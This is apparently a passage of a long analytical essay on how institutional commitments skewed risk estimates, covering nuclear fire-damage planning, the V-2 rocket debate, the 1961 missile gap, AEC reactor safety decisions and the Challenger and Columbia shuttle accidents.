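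In *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, three defence specialists, Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), support part of Eden's argument. They confirm that military damage calculations had left out fire, and they accept that fuller assessments might justify a smaller arsenal. But they explain the omission more simply than Eden does, saying that fire was hard to quantify, while blast seemed more important and more tractable. They give the same explanation for the omission of electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. Precision-bombing doctrine gave nobody a reason to ignore damaged electronics, so difficulty alone may explain much of what was left out. Eden can reply that fire was hard to quantify partly because the Air Force had spent very little effort on it. On either account, people had left out what they could not yet calculate, and the final figures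 did not show that anything was missing.

### How fire nearly entered the war plan

Brode began to draw attention to fire in the late 1970s. He started from basic physics rather than the patchy records of past fires. A large weapon would start so many fires at once that how any one of them spread would matter much less. In a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage, even allowing for weather and civil defence. The agency paid for more work, and over the decade Brode's group developed a method that could have added fire to the existing Vulnerability Numbers.

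War planners kept asking for a little more research. In passages from Eden's book reprinted in Physics Today (2005), they wonder whether the difference in damage is worth the time and cost, and put off the decision for "probably another year". Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the joint targeting staff, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. He still doubted that anyone could predict fire, and he did not think it mattered. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", because the attack was already devastating and fire could only make it worse.

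Colley's answer makes sense if the planner's job is to guarantee that a target will be destroyed. Leaving out an uncertain effect is then the cautious choice, because any fire only adds to the damage. But leaving out fire also makes estimates of deaths too low and estimates of how many weapons to buy too high. The staff's rule was prudent for its own problem, but people with different problems relied on the results.

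If this was a mistake, nothing happened afterwards to expose it. Bakich, in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, observes that organisations are least likely to change their methods when the harm from keeping them is small or slow to appear. A bridge designer who misjudges the wind may find out within months, but nuclear planners have never had to compare a predicted attack with a real one. Brode kept working on the subject and wrote a guide to nuclear fire for another defence agency in 2000. Eden wrote in 2006 that those who wanted fire in the war plan had lost and were still losing.

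### Conspiracy, inertia or horror

The sharpest public attack came from the physicist Zimmerman (2005), who accused Eden of inventing a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire in his *Physics Today* review of *Whole World on Fire*. He thought that the planners were overworked officials doing their assigned job, and that government agencies tend towards inertia. He also complained that she had chosen a weapon exploding too close to the ground to produce the full blast damage, which made fire look more important by comparison.

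Zimmerman had misread some of his own notes and criticised Eden for a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level, which does not appear in her book. He later apologised but kept his objection to the height of her explosion, and supported it with a calculation. Blast effects are comparable when the heights of two explosions are in the same ratio as the cube roots of their yields. Eden's 300-kiloton weapon is 20 times as powerful as the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7. Since the Hiroshima bomb exploded at roughly 1,800 feet, the equivalent height for Eden's weapon would be nearly 5,000 feet. Brode replied that 1,500 feet was reasonable for an attacker who wanted to destroy the Pentagon and the floors beneath it. They can both be right, because Eden's scenario may be a realistic attack on one building and still be a poor basis for comparing blast with fire across a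 whole city.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Zimmerman accepts that very large weapons, which made up much of the Cold War arsenal, do their widest damage by fire. But he denies that planners could have calculated this damage in time, pointing out that no reliable method existed before the 1980s. Brode blames the way research effort was divided and says that early planning might have been different if fire had received as much study as blast. He calls Eden's findings "arguable" but hard to refute, though he is defending a book that presents his own work favourably. Zimmerman's defence does not cover the period after a method became available in the 1980s, and he himself remarks in his reply that the targeting agencies failed to change for five decades, even after they had good new information.

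On the question of conspiracy, Eden (2005) protested in her own letter that she had argued against organisational interests as the explanation. Some of the evidence supports her. Colley was an admiral, so the Air Force's desire for bombers and missiles does not easily explain his decision, and Brode, who had worked inside the system, doubted that he could have missed a conspiracy. The episode that Morse described is harder to reconcile with her view. Officials who thought a study was mistaken could have filed it away. Destroying every copy looks more like an attempt to protect the position that the armed forces needed large weapons. Organisational interests may be part of the explanation for 1957, even if habit was most of it over the whole period.

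Hughes suggests instead that planners may have avoided the subject because burning cities was too horrible to contemplate, or because they feared that the public would turn against nuclear weapons if it knew. Eden had looked for both motives and found neither. The military showed no particular sensitivity about fire and no worry that its calculations would leak. Curtis LeMay, the general who directed the fire-bombing of Japan, spoke about it cheerfully. Eden grants that research on the most senior officers might find more unease than she found lower down. But if planners avoided fire because it was too horrible, it is hard to explain why they were willing to calculate the damage from blast, which kills people by collapsing buildings on them.

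The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made two criticisms of the book, which Eden answered in her reply to her critics. He thought she had neglected presidents and their policies. She responded that presidential directives leave the military much freedom over the details, and that she had seen no sign that the White House influenced the 1992 decision against rethinking fire. He also suspected that Brode's computer model contained "knobs", adjustable factors that a modeller can change until the answer looks right. Eden admitted that she had not asked about this when she wrote the book. Her preliminary enquiries after publication suggested that scientists who study weapons effects rely on such adjustments less than weapons designers do, but these enquiries were too limited to establish how well the model works.

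This matters because Eden decided, as the previous section describes, to treat a disputed scientific question as settled. She had planned to describe two groups of experts without choosing between them, but Postol and Brode convinced her as she worked. Their reasoning was straightforward and agreed with the historical data, and Postol could explain why the other side had drawn the wrong conclusions from models that were too small in scale. David Dessler, a political scientist, then told her that people may go on arguing about a question after the science is resolved, and that taking a side would make a more interesting book. Making a book more interesting is a worrying reason to treat a scientific question as settled, though Eden also had other reasons.

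If Eden is wrong about the physics, the planners were right that nobody could predict fire well enough for planning, and there was no failure for her to explain. Part of her account would still hold, because the documents show that the military measured blast for decades, fireproofed a test house, and dismissed mass fire in 1961 without a serious method for studying it.

### The German rocket

Germany's V-2 rocket first flew successfully in October 1942 and first struck London in September 1944. In between, British officials argued about whether it existed. The best-known account of the argument is *Most Secret War* (1978), the memoir of R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry. Jones was on the winning side, which is a reason for slight caution about his account.

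An anonymous German source had mentioned rocket research as early as 1939. In March 1943 British eavesdroppers heard two captured generals talking about large rockets, and the following month Churchill asked his son-in-law Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. That June, Jones found what looked like a rocket in an aerial photograph of Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast.

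Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, did not believe it. Nor did several of the government's rocket specialists, including Alwyn Crow, who ran British rocket development. Britain's military rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, and these men assumed that a German rocket would too. On that assumption their disbelief was justified. A rocket's final speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is

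v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the fuelled rocket, m₁ is its mass when the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. In a solid-fuel rocket the whole casing acts as the combustion chamber, so it must be strong enough to hold the pressure and therefore heavy. Suppose that fuel makes up a third of the total weight, which would have been generous for a British rocket of the time. Then m₀/m₁ is 1.5, and with an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second the rocket reaches at most 0.8 kilometres per second.

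The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Only its small combustion chamber had to withstand the full pressure, so its tanks could be thin, and fuel and oxygen made up about 70% of its launch weight. That gives a mass ratio of about 3.2 and an ideal speed of 2.3 kilometres per second. Gravity and air resistance reduced this to about 1.6 kilometres per second, enough to travel about 200 miles. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so the solid-fuel rocket would go only about a quarter as far, even with no losses.

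The same assumption misled people who did believe in the rocket. A solid-fuel weapon had to be enormous to carry a large warhead over the reported distance, and Sandys's advisers imagined one weighing 60 tons or more, with as much as ten tons of explosive. These figures made Cherwell doubt the reports even more. At a meeting with Churchill on 29 June 1943, he suggested that the objects at Peenemünde were dummies meant to distract the British from some other weapon. Jones answered that a hoax would be strange because it would invite an air raid on one of Germany's most important research stations, which the British did bomb that August.

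Jones asked whether the reports were independent of one another and whether they agreed with the photographs, and he thought they were good enough even though he did not yet know how the rocket worked. Suppose Cherwell was 90% sure that the fuel was solid, and gave a solid-fuel rocket a 1% chance of being real and a liquid-fuel one a 50% chance. His overall estimate should have been 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%, with nearly all of it coming from the liquid-fuel possibility he considered unlikely. An adviser who dismisses the 10% chance of liquid fuel as a technicality is left with an estimate below 1%, and is then likely to see the photograph as a trick.

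Isaac Lubbock, an oil company engineer, had been developing an engine that burned petrol with liquid oxygen under a contract with the British government. Sandys's investigators did not bring him in until the autumn of 1943, months after the argument had started. Knowledge of liquid fuel was available in Britain, but the officials responsible for rockets had spent years on cordite and consulted people who had done the same. Cherwell still had doubts at a meeting in October, where Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, said that the evidence might not be conclusive but that a jury would convict.

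Cherwell was wrong to doubt that the rocket existed, but he was right about several things that his opponents got wrong. The real rocket was much smaller than the one Sandys's advisers had described. It weighed about 13 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton. Cherwell thought that a rocket made little sense as a weapon and that a pilotless aircraft would be a better way to deliver the same explosive. The Germans also built a pilotless aircraft, the V-1 flying bomb, which reached London three months before the V-2 and carried a warhead of similar size at a small fraction of the cost. V-2s killed more than 2,500 people in Britain, far fewer than the government had feared. Cherwell's view of what a rocket could do would have been a better guide than Sandys's for planning the evacuation of London.

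Commitment to solid fuel may not explain Cherwell's mistake, either. He and Sandys were on bad terms, and he may have attacked the report because Sandys wrote it. He also underestimated how much money the German government would waste, so he thought it unlikely to build a rocket that was a poor bargain. That reasoning had nothing to do with cordite. The case for a frame is stronger for Crow and his colleagues, who had worked with only one kind of fuel.

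### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The official figures appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret documents in which the intelligence agencies set out a common view and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. In June 1961 the agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union then had ready.

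| Agency | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | at least 120 | about 50, in a dissent |
| State Department | 75–125 | 10–25, the agreed text |
| CIA | 50–100 | 10–25, the agreed text |
| Army | a few | 10–25, the agreed text |
| Navy | a few | 10–25, the agreed text |
| **Actually deployed** | **4** | **4** |

The four launchers were at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Counting the Soviet test pads in Kazakhstan would raise the total slightly. The figures fell in September mainly because Corona, the first American spy satellites, had by then photographed many of the places where launchers might have been.

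The order of the June figures seems to reflect competition over budgets. The Air Force owned the American bombers and land-based missiles and wanted more of both, and a large Soviet force was the best reason to buy them. The Army and the Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest figures. Because the Army and Navy agreed, there were four positions in June. If the order had been random, the Air Force would have come top and the other two services bottom one time in twelve. That is suggestive. The agencies had lined up in much the same way the year before, but this adds little because largely the same people were interpreting much the same evidence.

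But the Navy was also building Polaris, a missile carried by submarines. Submarines would become more valuable if the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs to destroy American missiles on land, so the Navy also had a reason to exaggerate. The Army was developing a system to shoot down incoming missiles and could have used a bigger threat to justify funding it. Yet both services gave low figures. They may have cared more about cutting the Air Force's share of the budget than about promoting their own weapons, but if they had given high figures, a critic could just as easily have attributed those to their interest in promoting their own weapons.

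The State Department is a more serious problem for the budget explanation. It had no missiles and stood to gain no squadrons from a high figure, yet its estimate was above the CIA's. A missile budget can hardly have led its analysts astray. They may have been influenced by the confidence of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who boasted of factories turning out missiles in large numbers. A government that planned to threaten its neighbours with missiles might well have built some first.

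Several other things pushed the figures up. Before Corona, American spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and those flights had ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. Analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build. They got this right, but they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would want most of those missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. It needed a huge launch pad and used liquid oxygen, which boils away in storage, so the leadership deployed a handful and waited for a better design.

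The Air Force's June figure was too high by at least 116 launchers, and the CIA's midpoint of 75 was too high by 71. If the CIA is a fair baseline, roughly three-fifths of the Air Force's error came from causes that also affected an agency with no bombers to protect, and interest or doctrine could account for the other two-fifths. The CIA is an imperfect baseline, since it had a reputation to protect and had itself predicted large Soviet forces. Still, even without the Air Force's bias, the government's estimate would have been nearly twenty times the actual number.

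Air Force officers had an honest reason to lean towards a high number. If their service underestimated the enemy, its bases would be hit first. Suppose that underestimating by one missile does four times as much harm as overestimating by one. The planner should then prepare for a number that he thinks has an 80% chance of being high enough, rather than the middle of his range. This is sensible when deciding how many bases to protect, but it is a mistake in a document that is supposed to give the most probable figure, because readers may add their own safety margin without realising that the Air Force has already included one.

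Doctrine may have mattered as much as money. The Air Force had built itself around the belief that a massive strike from the air could decide a war, and officers who held that belief would naturally expect the Soviet high command to share it. If they saw only empty forest, they would conclude that the launchers were well hidden. In the September revision, new photographs led the CIA to cut its midpoint from 75 to under 18, a factor of more than four. The Air Force cut its figure by a factor of 2.4 and stayed at twice the top of the agreed range. It responded to the evidence but gave it less weight than the others did. Sincere belief in Soviet striking power would explain this, but so would a wish to defend the Air Force's budget, and the estimates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

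The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, though both had a reason to prefer a low number. They gave more weight to the failure to find launch sites after years of searching, which was good reasoning whatever their motives. Because the services and agencies recorded their dissents, a reader of the June estimate could see that the evidence supported several answers. The CIA tried more deliberate competition in 1976, in the Team B exercise.

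In the missile gap case, a strong commitment went with an overestimate of the threat, whereas in the other two it went with an underestimate of what a weapon could do. A reviewer who looked for bias only in neglected dangers would have missed the Air Force's inflated figure, and might even have praised it as prudent.

### What an archive can establish

Dated documents are especially valuable because they establish the order of events. They allowed Eden to find that the Air Force had its blast method years before the joint staff declared firestorms unpredictable, so the people who made that judgement could already measure blast instead. Dated estimates also offer some protection against hindsight. Nobody in Washington had the September photographs in June 1961, so it is fairer to compare the June figures with those of other agencies at the time than with the true figure of four, which makes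 them look absurd.

Archives can also show why a forecast was wrong, sometimes in one sentence. Colley's description of fire as "gravy", meaning a bonus, explains how a professional could hear that his damage figures were far too low and see no reason to correct them. A table of forecasting errors would show that the figures were low but wouldn't explain the cause.

The gaps in the record are not random. The study that Morse described survives only because he complained about it. Censors have cut large parts of the joint staff's 1961 report, and when Burr published his collection in 2004, the documents on the decision to end Brode's research were still secret. Historians fill such gaps with interviews, which favour people who are alive and willing to talk. Cunningham wondered at times whether Eden had relied too heavily on a few central figures, although he thought her wider evidence mostly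 resolved this concern.

Even full declassification would not reveal how often commitment misleads an organisation, because historians choose cases in which something went wrong. If 20 of 200 organisations with strong doctrines overlooked a serious danger, and historians wrote books about five of the 20, a reader would know five detailed stories of failure but could not tell whether the failure rate was 10% or 90%. She would also need to know how often organisations without a strong doctrine made the same kind of mistake, because if 20 in 200 of those did too, doctrine would have made no difference to the rate.

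Eden extends her argument to the *Titanic*, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the fireproofing of the World Trade Center. These cases cover a wider range of subjects, but all of them are disasters. Zimmerman objects that they are not parallel to the nuclear case, since each involved one or two events and engineers learned the lesson quickly, whereas the nuclear planners continued in their error for decades. His objection suggests a better comparison than adding another disaster. Researchers could select organisations by their doctrine before knowing the outcomes, then record which ones overlooked a danger and how long each took to correct itself. The selection would have to include successes such as the Air Force's work on blast, where the same precision-bombing doctrine gave analysts a reason to study the problem closely, and they got it right.

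## Official inquiries and histories: reactor safety and the space shuttle

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and also to decide whether those stations were safe, two jobs that were hard to combine. NASA likewise judged the dangers of the space shuttle, which it had designed and promised to fly often. Investigators later saw both agencies' internal papers, so they could compare what officials believed with what the agencies announced.

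### A permit before the answers

Drawing on Mazuzan and Walker's official history, *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) describes an early clash between the AEC's two jobs. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking.

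The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one and labelled it "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety. But he thought the safety questions would probably be answered, and that waiting might delay an important programme. The company would need a second licence before it could run the reactor, which was a safeguard, but an official who found a serious flaw at that stage would have had to reject a finished plant.

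### The accident study that the AEC withheld

Companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress considered adding $500 million of government cover and asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 report usually called WASH-740. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, but admitted that this was little more than an educated guess. Their worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. Congress passed the insurance law, the Price–Anderson Act, with little debate.

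The law was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked almost in passing for an updated study. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), some AEC officials expected more reassuring results because engineers had learned a great deal since 1957. But reactors had grown, so the new study assumed a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, up from 100 to 200 in the first. The Brookhaven scientists also assumed that the safety systems would fail, since nobody could show that this was impossible. One early estimate reached 45,000 deaths. The scientists later left out casualties, but they put the damage at $17 billion and said that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

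The AEC hoped that a low probability would offset these figures, and hired a consulting firm to estimate one. From 1,500 reactor-years of experience, the firm could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This limit was about as low as the data allowed, because if the true chance were one in 500, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5%. The consultants believed that the real risk was smaller, and expert judgement suggested a figure as low as one in a billion, which is two million times lower than the data could support.

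Any result from the study would now be awkward for the AEC. A frightening worst case would help opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry, while a mild one would suggest that reactor owners did not need government insurance. John Palfrey, a commissioner, told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on city dwellers but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

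An official in the division that promoted reactors suggested studying "reasonable" accidents instead of the worst one. The steering committee never seriously considered this, and Brookhaven kept its assumptions. The AEC instead limited what it published. It showed the drafts to an industry committee, which wanted them withheld. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter, conceding that the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957 but giving no figures. One commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study. Palfrey, who had at first argued for publication, told a campaigner that no new report existed or was planned.

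The AEC had some reason not to publish the study, because it contained no breakthrough in method, its probabilities were weak, and opponents had quoted the first report out of context. Walker, who wrote as a historian employed by the AEC's successor with full access to the files, accepts that scientists lost little when the AEC withheld it. He still concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator. In the terms used earlier, this was misstatement more than bias, because the scientists kept their estimates despite the pressure and the agency hid the result.

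### Water that missed the core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system pumps in more. Engineers had trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold even a melted core. In 1967 a task force told the AEC that a large reactor's containment building might not hold one. Emergency cooling therefore became the main protection for the public, but engineers had tested it only in small laboratory experiments.

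The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho, but poor management, a redesign and tight budgets delayed it for years. Annual spending on safety research for existing types of reactor fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, while the AEC prioritised breeder reactors. The government's budget office asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. Issuing those licences had made it harder for the AEC to say how much it still needed to learn.

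People who knew the same facts disagreed about how much of this research was needed. The manufacturers thought much of it unnecessary, the outside experts wanted more of it quickly, and the AEC's regulatory staff took a position in between. The more a group stood to lose from delay, the less research it wanted. This pattern doesn't show who was right, because the manufacturers also knew their own designs best.

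In late 1970 researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power station, and it had one cooling loop where a real plant had at least two, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The tests showed that the engineers' prediction methods had missed something, though they could not show that a real system would fail. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge found that the metal tubes around the fuel could turn brittle at temperatures that the manufacturers considered safe.

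The AEC kept the results quiet, at first even from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim rules, including a limit of 2,300°F for the fuel tubes, before its own task force had finished its report. At the time, the AEC had more than fifty applications under review, several regions were short of electricity, congressional hearings were three days away, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. Walker judges that the timing was mainly political. But he reports that the regulatory staff sincerely thought the designs were sound, and the rules did restrict the industry. Manufacturers had to assume that all the water injected in the first phase of an accident would be lost, and some plants had to run at lower power.

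The public hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Some of the AEC's own experts criticised the interim rules, and the final version lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. In the Idaho reactor's nuclear tests, finally run in the late 1970s, emergency cooling worked better than in the cautious calculations. The AEC had been right about the emergency cooling hardware, but in 1971 it didn't have the evidence to be so confident.

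In 1979, a small valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, though the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators and industry had concentrated instead on the sudden break of a large pipe, as had their critics during the dispute over emergency cooling. A wish to promote reactors does not explain that mistake, because the large break was the more frightening case.

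By then the AEC no longer existed. Critics had objected to one agency both developing and regulating nuclear power, and after the oil embargo of 1973 President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate body. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the reassuring summary of a risk study that the AEC had commissioned, which suggests some new independence. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The NRC had inherited the AEC's assumptions about how accidents begin, and separating regulation from development had not corrected them.

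### Half of America's electricity

In 1962 the AEC predicted that nuclear plants might provide up to 50% of American generating capacity by 2000, but the actual share was about 12%. By the early 1970s officials were talking of around a thousand reactors by the end of the century, and about a hundred were running by then. The second comparison is less fair, because nearly everyone in the electricity business overestimated American demand, and that error affects the number of reactors much more than their share of capacity.

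For several years the AEC's 1962 forecast looked good. According to Walker and Wellock, nuclear plants made up 17% of the capacity that utilities bought in 1965 and 49% in 1967, which surprised even the manufacturers. General Electric and Westinghouse had been selling complete plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars to create a market. But utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978. The forecast erred in the direction that favoured the AEC's mission, but it was a single forecast stated as an upper limit, and the AEC could not have foreseen the oil crisis.

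### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and its members included the physicist Richard Feynman.

Feynman (1986), in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implies one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches. Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that the main engines would fail on a flight. The engineers wrote around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first declined to give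 a number and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000. Their answers fit the pattern in MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the sample is only four people.

Launch records supported the engineers' estimates of risk. Feynman cited a NASA safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was unattainable. By 2011 NASA had flown the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two in 135 flights would be 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million.

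Feynman considered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure Congress, which paid for the shuttle, or they may have believed the figure because their engineers' doubts never reached them. It would reflect bias if they believed it, but would be a misstatement if they were only trying to reassure Congress. Feynman did not claim to know which explanation was true.

### The rings on 23 flights

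Technicians assembled each booster from segments and sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint") with two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick. The designers intended that hot gas would never touch the rings. The boosters came down by parachute into the sea, so technicians could inspect the joints afterwards. They inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last; the boosters from the other flight sank. They found damage in the field joints on seven of the 23 flights.

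| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Condition of the rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | one ring eroded by 0.053 inches |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | erosion |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | erosion |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | erosion |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | erosion, and soot past the first ring in two joints |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | soot past the first ring in two joints |
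| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | slight erosion |

Engineers investigated each case and judged the risk acceptable. After one flight, they noted that gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode. He argued that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, because the beam was not meant to crack.

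The table shows no clear link between temperature and damage, which occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. The link appears only when the 16 flights without damage, all at 66°F or warmer, are added. All four flights below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the results.

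On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the joints would be at about 31°F. In a teleconference with NASA managers, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. NASA's managers pointed to the soot on the 75°F flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said the cold was taking the rings away from the conditions in which they worked well, but he could not say by how much. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to launch, and the company withdrew its objection.

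The Rogers Commission criticised the managers for comparing only the flights with damage. In 1989, three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, used the full record to estimate at least a 13% chance that the joints would fail catastrophically at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. Boisjoly later helped write a defence of the engineers, pointing out that on that night they did not have the joint temperatures for every flight. The complete chart came partly from the investigation. Even with it, the engineers could not have reliably predicted what would happen at 31°F, which was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. They did argue that NASA should not launch outside its experience, and that argument did not depend on showing a trend.

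### Rule-breakers or rule-followers

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching to accommodate a major customer, and that NASA's booster managers had kept problems from their superiors. In 1985 NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint because of damage to a different booster joint from the one that later failed, then waived it for every later flight. Many readers concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken the rules.

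Vaughan began her research with much the same expectation, but changed her mind when she read the records. She found that a waiver was a procedure under NASA's rules, with its own paperwork and review, not a way round them. The managers had reported what the rules required. They also rejected the engineers' warning by the standard they would have applied to any claim, because claims in NASA's culture had to be backed by numbers and Boisjoly had offered an observation. The earlier decisions to fly are her original example of the normalisation of deviance.

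The two accounts overlap, since the commission titled a chapter "An Accident Rooted in History". They differ most over the teleconference. Before earlier flights Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove the launch would fail. Vaughan's explanation is enough if NASA normally questioned recommendations to fly as hard as it questioned this recommendation to wait. Otherwise, the managers were holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Witnesses from Thiokol said this reversal of the burden of proof was unusual, which counts against her on this point, but she has the better evidence on the years of waivers before the teleconference.

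### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. The crew of seven died on re-entry sixteen days later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the board found that it had on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Three months before Columbia's last flight, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a booster, and they had kept flying. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes and did not get them. An analyst ran a computer model that predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles. His colleagues discounted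 the result because the model usually overestimated damage. But its makers had tested it on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit Columbia, so nobody knew whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage in this case. Investigators later fired foam at a section of wing and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

The board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but she worked with the board and helped write its report, so its agreement supports her theory less than an independent board's would. But she had published the theory seven years before Columbia was lost, so she could not have fitted it to that accident.

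### Companies, competitors and witnesses

Neither the AEC nor NASA had commercial rivals, but both depended on companies that did. General Electric and Westinghouse were competing for the same customers when they offered reactors of 1,000 megawatts, although utilities had run nothing larger than about 200 megawatts. Thiokol was negotiating a new contract with NASA, which was considering a second supplier of boosters. In both cases the wish to win or keep business encouraged the companies to be confident, and nothing in either record suggests that competition made them more careful.

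Competition might still discourage weak safety claims elsewhere, because a rival gains by exposing them, whereas nobody else was selling shuttle flights to NASA. Liability can also make a firm cautious, but the Price–Anderson Act had removed much of that pressure from reactor owners. Like the AEC, AI developers judge the dangers of what they promote, but Congress has not capped their liability in the same way. They are also harder for outsiders to monitor. The campaigner who accused the AEC of suppressing its accident study knew of the study because a commissioner had mentioned it in a speech. A private company has less reason to mention such a study publicly, and it has no congressional committee that it must keep informed.

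Investigators with legal powers can obtain evidence that is harder for historians to get, since historians have to wait for documents and depend on what people wrote down. The Rogers Commission could question the participants under oath within weeks, and it learned from them about the off-line discussion at Thiokol, which no minutes recorded. The Columbia board could collect the wreckage and test a wing. But inquiries also have commitments of their own. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that Rogers pressed Feynman to soften his criticism to protect NASA's budget, and that Feynman threatened to resign unless the commission printed the criticism, which it did as an appendix.

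Inquiries, like historians, work backwards from a known failure, so they are prone to the same hindsight bias. When Columbia flew, NASA had waivers in force for more than 3,000 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle. Engineers had presumably written memos expressing concern about many of them, but nobody has gone back to read the memos about components that never failed.

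## Experiments on how people judge evidence against their own position

Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their figure of 1 in 100,000, and it is similarly unclear whether the Air Force believed its missile-gap estimates. Historians cannot rerun those years with different officials, but experimenters can approximate this by showing the same evidence to people with opposite views, or by assigning people a side at random, and then comparing their judgements. Random assignment also ensures that people did not pick a side to suit their existing beliefs.

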